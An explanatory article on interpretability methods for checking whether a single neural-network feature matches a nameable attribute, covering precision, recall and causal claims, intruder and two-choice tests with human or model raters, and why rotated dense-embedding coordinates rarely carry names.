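# Testing whether a single learned feature matches an attribute people can name

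## What a feature is and what it means for it to match an attribute

A neural network turns its input, whether a sentence or a photograph, into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers turns one such list into another. Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and how they work, and much of it is about whether any single number in these lists tracks something a person can name, such as "striped" or "about tennis".

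A representation is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a text, and returns a vector *f(x)* of *d* numbers, where *d* is often in the thousands. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". From the vector alone, one should be able to recover that the text is about tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, concerns a championship match in England, and reports a decisive win. Each of these is an attribute, a property of inputs that people can name and agree on when they see it. Ordinary training does not reserve a number in the vector for any of them.

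### Coordinates, directions and sparse autoencoder features

A feature is one number that a network, or an add-on to it, computes for every input. Its value on a particular input is its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the same broad notion, which covers any function that returns a single number for each input.

The simplest feature is a coordinate, one entry of the vector. A direction is a weighted sum of coordinates, *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*f*<sub>d</sub>(*x*), with the same weights for every input. A coordinate is a direction with all its weight on one entry. Word embeddings assign a vector to each word, and subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction that roughly tracks gender.

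Whether coordinates deserve more attention than other directions depends on what the network does with them next. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that the coordinates of word embeddings are not special. If a random invertible linear transformation is applied to all the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that follow, every coordinate changes but the network's outputs stay the same. There is therefore no reason to expect a coordinate to mean more than any other direction. The argument does not apply where a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, as language models do in some of their hidden layers. These coordinates are called neurons, and it at least makes sense to ask what one of them responds to.

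A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an add-on network that rewrites a dense vector as a combination of a few active, non-negative features from a large set. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rewrote the activations of 512 neurons in a very small language model as combinations of 4,096 features, most of them zero on any given piece of text.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves it for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Under that definition, every feature already matches a concept. The looser sense doesn't assume a match, so it is better suited to testing whether there is one.

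### Why one number may carry several attributes

A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated attributes. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who sees only a high activation cannot tell which of the two is in the picture.

One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more attributes than a vector has coordinates by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five artificial attributes into two numbers and then recover them. When the attributes were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each attribute was rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions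 are 72 degrees apart, so an input that has only the first attribute still gives a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, on each neighbouring direction. Such false readings do little harm as long as rare attributes seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can cut the small ones to zero.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that attributes can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the axes. If two such attributes are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate responds equally to both. Training can also favour a mixed neuron because it gives a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next word. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires on only one context, and falls to ln 2, about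 0.7, if it fires on two. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Six claims behind one name

Even a feature that looks clean leaves the sentence "this feature means X" ambiguous. It can stand for at least six claims, which need different evidence:

1. *Extremes*: the inputs on which the feature is highest have X.
2. *Precision*: most of the inputs on which it is active have X.
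3. *Recall*: most of the inputs that have X activate it.
4. *Degree*: its value grows with the amount of X.
5. *Controlled change*: changing only X in an input changes its value.
6. *Use*: the network uses the feature for X.

An image network might have a feature that responds to blurred grass seen from close to the ground, yet the twenty photographs that activate it most strongly all show dogs. People who photograph a dog crouch to its height and focus on its face, so the strongest cases of blurred grass in the collection come almost entirely from dog pictures. The extremes claim is true here, and a researcher who looks only at the top twenty will label the feature "dog".

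The other five claims are false. Further down the ranking, the feature is also active on football boots, picnic blankets and mushrooms, which together outnumber the dogs. It is zero for dogs on sofas, and most of the dogs in the collection are on sofas. A larger dog lowers the activation because it hides more of the grass. Replacing the dog with a cat of the same size doesn't change the activation. When the feature is set to zero throughout, the network recognises dogs as well as before but starts to mistake lawns for carpets.

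Real features rarely fail so completely, but in practice one claim can hold better than another. Bricken and colleagues examined an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This strongly supports precision, although the share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Recall is weaker because the feature misses the common prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, which activates a different feature of the same autoencoder.

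Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, checked recall on a larger scale. They gave a language model examples of text that activated a feature, had it write similar texts, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts, so poor imitations do not explain the misses. The study left out rare features and those that stopped activating when their own examples were shortened, so the features it tested lean towards reliable ones.

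Precision and recall pull a name in opposite directions. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Call it "dog" and every dog activates it, but only two of its three active pictures fit the name. Call it "animal" and all three active pictures fit, while half the animals leave it silent. Only "pet" passes on both counts. A check of one claim alone therefore rewards names that are too broad or too narrow. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) makes this complaint about work on labelling neurons, which in its account mostly asks whether the labelled stimulus activates the neuron and neglects what else does. (The terms themselves are a trap: Oikarinen and colleagues attach "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the name as a predictor of the activation.)

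The degree claim is easy to confuse with the gradient in the Arabic example. In that example, a higher activation means a token is more likely to be Arabic, but a token either is Arabic or isn't, so there is no amount for the activation to track. Many tests cannot check the degree claim. For example, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring descriptions of features, has a language model rate whether a text expresses a concept clearly, partly or not at all, and then discards the texts rated "partly".

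The last two claims are about what causes the feature's value to change and what that value affects in turn. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) distinguishes experiments that change a concept in the input and measure the neuron from experiments that change the neuron and measure the output. For example, an experimenter can edit the input by changing the subject of a sentence from singular to plural. If a neuron's value changes as a result, that supports controlled change for grammatical number, but it doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on the neuron.

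That gap can be wide. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe an SAE feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that fires strongly on the word "primary". When they raised its value while the model was writing, low and medium settings had no visible effect on the topic, and a high setting made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in a later layer, fired most strongly on tokens that were not words for hair, yet raising it produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair. A feature can therefore have a clear effect related to X while failing the extremes claim for X, so the six claims are not a sequence in which each presupposes the one before. Among the features that Arad and colleagues sampled, those that closely tracked the input seldom had a strong effect on the output.

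Forcing a feature's activation up shows what the feature can do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does. Bricken and colleagues also set the Arabic feature to zero on real text, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. This experiment comes closer to testing the use claim. But *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that switching a neuron off shows how much the network relies on it, not whether its description is accurate.

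### Scales, and attributes that do not apply

Several of the claims depend on the word "active", which assumes that a value of zero has a meaning. *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations*, a blog post on word embeddings, illustrates the difficulty with cuteness. If one coordinate stood for cuteness, "kitten" and "puppy" should score high, "mole" and "badger" lower, and "rat" and "zombie" far below zero. This scale has two ends, and both should be named. Cuteness doesn't apply to words like "wind" and "cement", so the post proposes giving them a score of exactly zero. A dense embedding, in which nearly every coordinate is non-zero for every word, gives "cement" a cuteness score anyway, and a reader who sees a middling score can't tell whether the word is neither very cute nor very repellent, or whether cuteness doesn't apply to it.

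Most attributes people would think of naming do not apply to most things. Being about tennis, for example, has no opposite, so the texts that score lowest on a tennis feature need not have anything in common. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which people listing the properties of things named a few characteristic ones and left out what was absent. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but would be unlikely to add that it lacks the Statue of Liberty.

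Which claims are worth checking depends on whether the attribute is simply present or absent or lies on a two-ended scale. For an attribute like tennis, a feature value of zero can mean "absent", so precision and recall are straightforward to interpret. A two-ended scale has no natural point at which the feature becomes active, so any precision figure depends on a cut-off the researcher has chosen. The case for a match then has to rest mainly on the degree claim.

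### A name as a hypothesis

People rely on a feature's name when deciding how to use it. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature called "harmful requests". Studying it can reveal how the model handles harmful input in general if it fires on all harmful requests. If it fires on only a narrow subset, the study supports only a narrow conclusion, and readers can't tell this from the name. The stakes are higher for an engineer who uses such a feature as an alarm, because it would miss harmful requests outside that subset.

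A feature's name covers far more inputs than anyone looked at when choosing it, so it is a hypothesis about activations nobody has seen yet. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron described as "years between 2000 and 2003", which should be active on "2001" and inactive on "pizza". Each such string tests the description. They sampled 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, from those whose descriptions, written by GPT-4, had received the highest automatic scores. On average, 64% of the test sentences that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the test sentences that activated the neuron fitted the description.

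A prediction may fail because the feature was badly named. Puri and colleagues found a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but was labeled "belt". Sentences written to fit that label did not reliably activate the feature, although it was coherent. Names can also be ambiguous. English speakers, for example, disagree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003. And a feature may track something people have no word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, so the lack of a good name does not show that a feature is noise.

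Someone who compares one feature with thousands of candidate names on a small set of inputs will also find some name that fits well by coincidence. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats choosing a name as a learning problem. The gap between how well the chosen name fits the inputs used to choose it and how well it fits in general depends on the number of candidates and on how quickly the measure of fit converges as inputs are added. Oikarinen and colleagues ask for the usual safeguard in machine learning, which is to test a name on inputs separate from those that suggested it. Even a test of the extremes claim requires at least these held-out inputs.

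## Ranking held-out inputs and reading both ends

The most direct way to name a feature is to sort a collection of inputs by the feature's activation and look at those with the highest and lowest values. The researcher then tests the name on a separate collection.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to name one feature of a network that reads newspaper headlines, and has 20,000 headlines to work with.

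1. Set aside inputs that neither the network nor any add-on saw in training, and split them at random into a naming set and a test set. A network may have partly memorised its training examples, which can make a feature look cleaner than it is. Near-copies, such as two newspapers' versions of one agency report, belong in the same set. Otherwise the test set will contain headlines that the researcher has in effect already read.
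2. Compute the feature on every input in the naming set. A researcher who tries only the headlines that seem relevant will tend to get back a name already in mind. If the feature has a separate value for each word, or for each patch of an image, this step also needs a rule for combining them. The maximum favours a single striking detail, and the average favours something spread across the whole input.
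3. Sort the inputs by activation. The feature alone determines this order, so a few memorable examples can't stand in for the rest.
4. Read the top, the bottom and a sample near zero. The top suggests a name, and the bottom shows whether low values have a meaning of their own. The sample near zero guards against names that fit everything. If the twenty highest headlines all mention Europe, that counts for little when half of the ordinary ones do too.
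5. Write down a name that a stranger could apply, before opening the test set. "Tennis" leaves open whether a story about a player's divorce counts, and someone who settles such cases later will tend to settle them in the name's favour.
6. Compute the feature on the test set, draw inputs from the top, the bottom and near zero, shuffle them, and have a rater who can't see the activations mark the ones that fit the name. A rater who knew that a headline ranked high would look harder for tennis in it.

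If the rater marks 26 of 30 headlines from the top of the test set as fitting the name, and 1 of 30 from near zero, the name passes as a description of the top end. If the counts are 26 and 20, the name describes newspapers in general and hardly distinguishes this feature.

An aircraft classifier shows why the wording in step 5 matters. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations, ranked patches of held-out photographs on each feature, and examined the top 50. For one feature, most of these patches showed rear landing gear, some showed engines, and all came from Boeing 737s. "Landing gear" and "landing gear of a 737" fit that list about equally well. Choosing between them would require checking where the landing gear of other aircraft ranks. The list may also be less varied than its length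 suggests, because the classifier divides each photograph into 49 patches and one photograph can fill several of the 50 places unless the researcher allows only one patch from each.

### The bottom of a signed feature and of a non-negative one

A coordinate or direction of a dense embedding normally takes both positive and negative values. Which end counts as the top is arbitrary, because multiplying all the weights of a direction by −1 reverses the ranking and loses no information. A researcher who reads only the top may therefore miss the end where the inputs share an attribute people can name.

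The lowest-ranked inputs may be the opposite of the highest-ranked ones, as on the cuteness scale, where "zombie" lies far below "kitten". One name with two poles then covers the whole range. The two ends may instead be unrelated, such as tax law at the bottom and tennis at the top. That feature needs two names, but a reader can tell from the sign which one applies. The sign doesn't help with a neuron that gives high values to both cats and cars. If the lowest inputs have nothing in common, a name for the top leaves negative values unexplained.

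A signed feature's ordinary values are not always near zero. If every headline scores between 3 and 5, the sample of ordinary headlines should come from the middle of the ranking.

A sparse autoencoder's features are never negative, so a large group of inputs ties for lowest at zero. Sorting software lists ties in an arbitrary order, often the order of the file, so the "bottom twenty" may be twenty headlines from the same week. Anything they share then comes from that week's news. Drawing the twenty at random from all the inputs at zero avoids this.

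Inputs with zero activation can show what the feature misses, though not whether it has an opposite. If some of them are about tennis, the name "tennis" is too broad for the feature. When the attribute is rare, a random sample of zeros usually won't include any of these misses. Suppose one headline in 500 is about tennis and the feature misses every one of them. A random sample of 50 zeros would include a tennis headline only about 10% of the time. It is more informative to search the zeros for inputs that resemble the top-ranked ones, such as headlines that mention a racket or a tournament. It also helps to read the inputs with the weakest non-zero activations separately, because they show what is just enough to make the feature respond.

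### The intruder test

People can find something in common among almost any twenty items, so being able to name the top end is weak evidence that it is coherent. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) introduced a test of coherence that doesn't require anyone to come up with a name. They designed it for topic models, which find recurring topics in a collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and people usually interpret a topic by reading its most probable words. Researchers had commonly judged these models by how well they predicted unseen text, but the paper found that better predictors could have less meaningful topics, so a prediction score could not replace human judgment.

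Mayhew (2013) sets out the steps in slides on *Reading Tea Leaves*. The experimenter picks a topic at random, takes its five most probable words, and adds an intruder, a word improbable in this topic but probable in another. The experimenter then shuffles the six words and asks a person to find the one that doesn't belong. The word "mortgage" is easy to spot among "serve", "racket", "volley", "umpire" and "backhand", but not among "serve", "county", "glass", "Tuesday" and "copper".

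A more direct method is to have people rate a topic's quality, usually on a three-point scale. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes the intruder test as a behavioural measure of the same quality. The difference matters because a rater can invent a link between five unrelated words and call the topic coherent, but that link is little help in finding the intruder.

The test carries over to any feature that ranks items. Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, describe the usual rule for word embeddings, which is to pick an intruder that ranks in the bottom half of the coordinate under test and in the top 10% of some other coordinate. The second condition serves the same purpose as the original test's requirement that the intruder be probable in another topic. Without it, the intruder could be an obscure word that would stand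 out in any list. *Word Equations* (2020) handled this problem differently, by starting from the 20,000 most frequent words and drawing the intruder at random from the bottom half.

For a signed feature, the test also measures different things depending on where in the ranking the intruder comes from. An intruder from the middle tests whether people can tell the top items from ordinary ones, while one from the very bottom tests whether they can tell the two ends apart, which is easier when the ends are opposites. An intruder drawn from the bottom half could be either kind, so a researcher has to record each intruder's rank to know which difference people noticed.

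A common version has five items, four from the top and one intruder, so a person who guesses is right 20% of the time. Suppose people answer 20 such questions about one feature and get 12 right. Guessing would yield 4 on average. The probability of getting at least 12 right by guessing is

Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.2<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.8<sup>20−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 12 to *k* = 20, which is about 0.0001.

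Guessing is therefore a poor explanation for the result, at least if the tester examined only this feature and did not pick it out of thousands. The success rate is still uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 is about 36% to 81%, so people might recognise the feature only now and then or most of the time.

The calculation assumes 20 independent trials, which 20 people answering the same question do not provide. If the intruder is the only verb, or the only word with a capital letter, all 20 may find it without noticing anything about the feature. Each question therefore needs new top-ranked items and a new intruder. Careful experimenters also check that participants are paying attention. In a five-word version for topic models, *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) randomised the word order and included control questions with an obvious intruder.

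People's performance depends on the items as well as on the feature. Prouteau and colleagues ran a four-word version of the intruder task on French news text with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. Nineteen master's students in language processing judged 200 dimensions from each of three sets of sparse word vectors. In one task, the French words for "suffrage", "ballot box" and "legislative" appeared with the word for "sealing". The students identified the intruder without hesitation in only 31% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the set. Including tasks in which they hesitated between the intruder and another word raises the range to 53% to 60%. The students could express doubt instead of choosing one word, so the usual 25% chance level is only a rough guide to these figures.

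One of the three sets came from SPINE, a method by Subramanian and colleagues. They had used the intruder test to compare sparse with dense word vectors and found 75% accuracy for SPINE on the 15,000 most frequent English words. Prouteau and colleagues attribute the lower French figure mainly to their own much larger vocabulary, but the language, the number of words per question and the form of the answers also differed. An intruder score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which collection the items came from, and two features' scores are comparable only if their items came from the same collection.

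A feature can pass the intruder test while its name is wrong, because participants never see the name. *Word Equations* showed participants the dimension's label as a hint in some questions but not in others. Accuracy was higher with the hint (*p* = 0.04), which suggests the labels carried some information about the dimensions. The same comparison could test a proposed name for any feature, with a random name as a further control.

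### The two-choice test for images

Experiments on image networks often use a two-choice test. A person sees one group of images that activate a feature strongly and another group from the low end, then picks which of two new images activates the feature more. The person doesn't have to name the feature and may be unable to describe the difference. Guessing succeeds half the time, so each answer provides less information than in the intruder test. Someone guessing would get at least 12 of 20 answers right about a quarter of the time, whereas that score would be striking in an intruder test with five items.

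In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the test to find out whether larger and more accurate image networks have features that are easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. The features were 767 randomly chosen units, mostly layer channels, with activations averaged over the positions in an image.

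Crowd workers saw nine high and nine low reference images for a unit, with the two new images between them. They first had to pass practice trials. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed obvious control questions or answered suspiciously fast. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the checks.

People chose correctly in about 80% of the trials when the references were ordinary photographs, and the networks differed only slightly. Neither a larger network nor more training images made the units easier to understand. The newest designs in the comparison scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time. Synthetic references, which a computer optimises to activate a unit as strongly as possible, were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with them. Units that were active on few images were not noticeably easier to understand.

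The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the new images were among the most and least activating in the collection. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme new images and the same kind of references. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation, even though such images still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do, and it fell almost to chance with synthetic references. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile, and units that people had understood well in the easy version did not reliably stay easy to understand.

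The researchers checked whether the most extreme images formed a separate cluster with its own meaning, which would have made the harder version unfair. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of such a cluster. The experiment therefore supports claims about the extremes but gives much weaker support to claims about the rest of the range, where top examples can mislead. All the photographs came from the training set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, so most of the networks had already learned from the images that were new to participants.

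Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A sparse autoencoder can have many more features than GoogLeNet has units, so recent studies often replace the participants with a model.

### How much the low examples help

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave the two-choice test to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra to compare different kinds of evidence about a feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on two recent image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using each of four image collections (two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet), for a total of eight settings. In each setting they tested 1,000 features, with five pairs of held-out images per feature.

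They made the pairs hard on purpose. The two images had to be more alike in the encoder's overall representation than 99% of random pairs, while one activated the feature strongly and the other no more than 15% as much, so obvious differences, such as a bird in one and a lorry in the other, could seldom reveal the answer.

The researchers showed the model the highest-ranking training images for a feature, with the active regions marked in colour. In some conditions they also showed it images from the bottom of the ranking, and in others edited reconstructions, which show how a picture changes when the feature's value changes inside the encoder. They added (γ − 1)*zw* to the vector for each patch where the feature was most active, then used a decoder to turn the altered vectors back into an image. Here *z* is the feature's activation on the patch, *w* is its direction in the encoder's representation,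 and γ is the chosen strength. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the more activating image. The first two columns of numbers are for DINOv3, and the last is the average over all eight settings.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description written from top images | 62.8 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
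| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Top images and edited reconstructions | 68.2 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| Top images, bottom images and edited reconstructions | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Adding the bottom images to the top images helped most, raising accuracy in all eight settings by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gain was largest for birds and cars, where a feature's top images share many details unrelated to the feature. For example, twenty photographs of similar birds have beaks, branches and sky in common, and a photograph of a similar bird on which the feature is inactive rules out most of these. The feature was almost certainly zero on the bottom images, since Gu and colleagues had excluded features that were active too often. The low end is therefore worth reading even when its images share no attribute that people can name.

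Edited reconstructions added less. Adding them to both kinds of example changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, a change of less than a point in a single setting could be noise, but seven of the eight changes were positive. The reconstructions can help when ordinary photographs fit several interpretations. The examples for one feature suggested pale tail feathers, but also fitted the position of the tail or a bird in flight. Raising the feature's value turned the tail in the reconstruction whiter, which favoured the colour interpretation. However, when Gu and colleagues fed edited reconstructions back into the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

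Part of the gain from the bottom images might have come from visual matching, since the model could compare each test image with the examples. A smaller experiment with 200 bird features makes it unlikely that matching explains the whole gain. In that experiment, the model wrote a one-sentence description and then judged the pairs using only that description. It was correct 62.9% of the time with descriptions based on top images and 67.3% with descriptions based on both ends. Edited reconstructions did not improve the descriptions further (67.1%). When the model saw all the images directly, it reached 72.9%, so the descriptions left out some of the useful information in the examples.

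These accuracies aren't comparable to the 80% that people reached in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, because those participants judged the most extreme images available, while the model judged pairs selected to look alike. Even with the best evidence, the model was wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs. Some errors may come from the model's limitations, and others from features that no set of examples makes clear.

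### Further down the ranking

Someone who identifies an attribute in the first few images will want to know how far down the list it continues. Singla and Feizi (2021) needed to know this for *Salient ImageNet* so that they could label thousands of images without looking at each one. They were looking for cases where an image classifier relies on something other than the object it should recognise, such as the water around a duck. They used neurons from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its input, because earlier work had found such neurons easier to interpret.

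Singla and Feizi chose 232 ImageNet classes and the five most important neurons for each, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. For each pair, they took the images the network assigned to the class and showed crowd workers the five that activated the neuron most. Workers also saw coloured overlays marking the relevant regions, and versions of the images that exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. They judged whether what the neuron responded to was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 pairs, the majority judged that it was not part of the main object.

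Singla and Feizi tested whether the same attribute appeared lower in the ranking, using the 65 images of the class with the highest activations, about 5% of the class. Workers compared the top five of these with the bottom five and said whether the marked regions focused on the same attribute. The majority answered "same" for 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), so the top five images were usually enough to identify an attribute that continued through at least the next 60.

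The check covers only part of the ranking, since even the "lowest" five images were within the top 5% of their class. All the images came from the network's training data and belonged to one class, so the comparison would not reveal whether a neuron that responds to water in pictures of ducks responds to something else in pictures of aeroplanes. The workers also saw both groups with the relevant regions marked, which makes it easier to find a resemblance. A stricter version would include pairs of groups from two different neurons, to measure how readily people answer "same".

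People can also interpret a feature by looking across the entire sorted list. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) trained a network to predict which of three faces people would pick as the odd one out, using 638,180 judgments about 4,921 faces. The network learned 22 non-negative features. For each feature, the researchers sorted faces by activation into 100 columns of five and asked people to describe what they saw. The descriptions included "wide face", "balding" and "smiling expression". The last was surprising because the people who made the original judgments had been told to ignore expression, so a researcher who checked only a list of expected attributes might have missed it.

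Andrews and colleagues then took 20 faces from outside the original set and had people place each one above the column it most resembled, without telling them what the feature stood for. They collected 20 judgments per face for each of the 22 features, or 8,800 in total. For each face and feature, they averaged the activation in the chosen columns to get a human estimate. They used these estimates to calculate how similar each pair of faces should be, and compared the results with the similarities calculated from the network's activations. The rank correlation was 0.83, and 0.86 for a version of the network that allowed for differences between individual judges.

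This is evidence for the degree claim, because people had to place each face at a point on a scale, and yes-or-no answers would not have produced the agreement. But the correlation covers all 22 features at once, so a few features that nobody could read would lower it somewhat without showing which ones they were. The network also learned its features from human similarity judgments, so there was good reason to expect people to recognise them. The features of an ordinary classifier or language model don't have that advantage, and for them the placement test would have to be scored one feature at a time.

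## Why coordinates of dense embeddings rarely have a name

Someone who ranks inputs by one coordinate of an ordinary text or image embedding will usually find no attribute shared by the inputs at either end. The embedding often does encode attributes people can name, since a classifier that uses all the coordinates can recover them. But training rarely favors aligning an attribute with a single coordinate over spreading it across several.

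### Rotation leaves the loss unchanged

Many embedding models learn by comparing pairs. Training moves the vectors of related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, closer together and the vectors of unrelated inputs further apart. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, then depends only on dot products or distances between vectors. A rotation *R* turns the whole set of vectors about the origin without changing its shape, and its matrix satisfies *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*. For any two vectors *x* and *y*,

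(*Rx*)·(*Ry*) = *x*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*Ry* = *x*·*y*.

The squared distance between *x* and *y* is *x*·*x* + *y*·*y* − 2*x*·*y*, so distances stay the same too. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any unconstrained loss of this kind, every rotated copy of a solution is equally good. The network can usually produce the rotated copy as well, because its last step is typically multiplication by a weight matrix, which can absorb *R*.

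The smallest example has two attributes, A and B, and an embedding that gives each its own coordinate. Coordinate *a* is 1 if the input has A and 0 otherwise, and *b* does the same for B. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2. (Strictly, this also flips the sign of one axis, which changes no dot product.)

| Input | *a* | *b* | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
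| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking on *u* puts "both" first and ties "A only" with "B only". Ranking on *v* puts "A only" at one end and "B only" at the other, with "both" and "neither" tied in the middle. The dot products are the same as before: 0 between "A only" and "B only", 1 between either of them and "both", and 2 between "both" and itself. A loss that depends only on dot products therefore has the same value for the two embeddings, although only one has coordinates that match the attributes.

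If A is tennis and B is tax, the top of *u* holds a few headlines about tennis players on trial for tax evasion, followed by a mixture of tennis and tax stories. The ends of *v* seem much easier to name, since tennis stories are at the top and tax stories are at the bottom, and both names would pass a check on the extremes of a test set. But the headlines about tennis players' tax trials score zero on *v*, just as the weather forecast does, so the name "tennis" fails on recall.

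### Mixing hundreds of attributes

With more attributes, even a coordinate's highest and lowest values become hard to interpret. A random rotation in *d* dimensions spreads each attribute over all the coordinates, with a typical weight of 1/√*d* on each, or about 0.044 when *d* is 512. Suppose the original embedding had one coordinate for each of 512 attributes, and each headline has ten of them. After the rotation, a coordinate's value is the sum of ten small weights, some positive and some negative, and its standard deviation across headlines is about √(10/512), or 0.14. Being about tennis typically changes a headline's value by only about a third of that. The top-ranked headlines are those whose ten attributes have large positive weights, and two such headlines may have no attributes in common.

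The rotated coordinate is also almost never zero, so no group of inputs stands out as lacking whatever the coordinate measures. Wang and colleagues found almost no zeros in the vectors of SimCLR, an image encoder trained on pairs of images.

Positive and negative contributions to a dot product can also cancel across coordinates. In the example, "A only" and "B only" have nothing in common but have the same value on *u*. Their dot product gets +0.5 from *u* and −0.5 from *v*, so the total is zero, as training requires. Two unrelated inputs can therefore rank next to each other near the top of one coordinate, as long as other coordinates offset the agreement.

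Superposition makes matters worse. If a network stores 2,000 attributes in 512 coordinates, no rotation can give each attribute an axis to itself.

### Activation functions and privileged bases

The rotation argument shows that the loss gives no reason to expect readable axes, but something else in the network or its training might still favour them. Researchers call a set of directions favoured this way a privileged basis. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists activation functions, normalisers, initialisers and optimisers among the possible sources.

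Activation functions are the clearest case, because they usually act on each coordinate separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves all four inputs in the example unchanged in the original coordinates, but in the rotated ones it turns "B only" from (0.71, −0.71) into (0.71, 0). This raises the dot product of "A only" and "B only" from 0 to 0.5, so the rotation no longer preserves dot products. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the classical result that the only invertible linear maps that give the same result whether they are applied before or after ReLU are reorderings of the coordinates combined with positive rescalings.

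Experiments confirm that the activation function's axes matter. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested a small image network with 24 neurons whose activation function worked along axes other than the coordinate axes. After training, the representations lined up with the activation function's axes, not the coordinate axes. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), Brown, Vyas and Bansal took an image classifier with 92% accuracy and randomly rotated the values entering a layer's activation functions. They then froze that layer, retrained the later ones, and repeated the process layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when random, untrained layers replaced the frozen ones.

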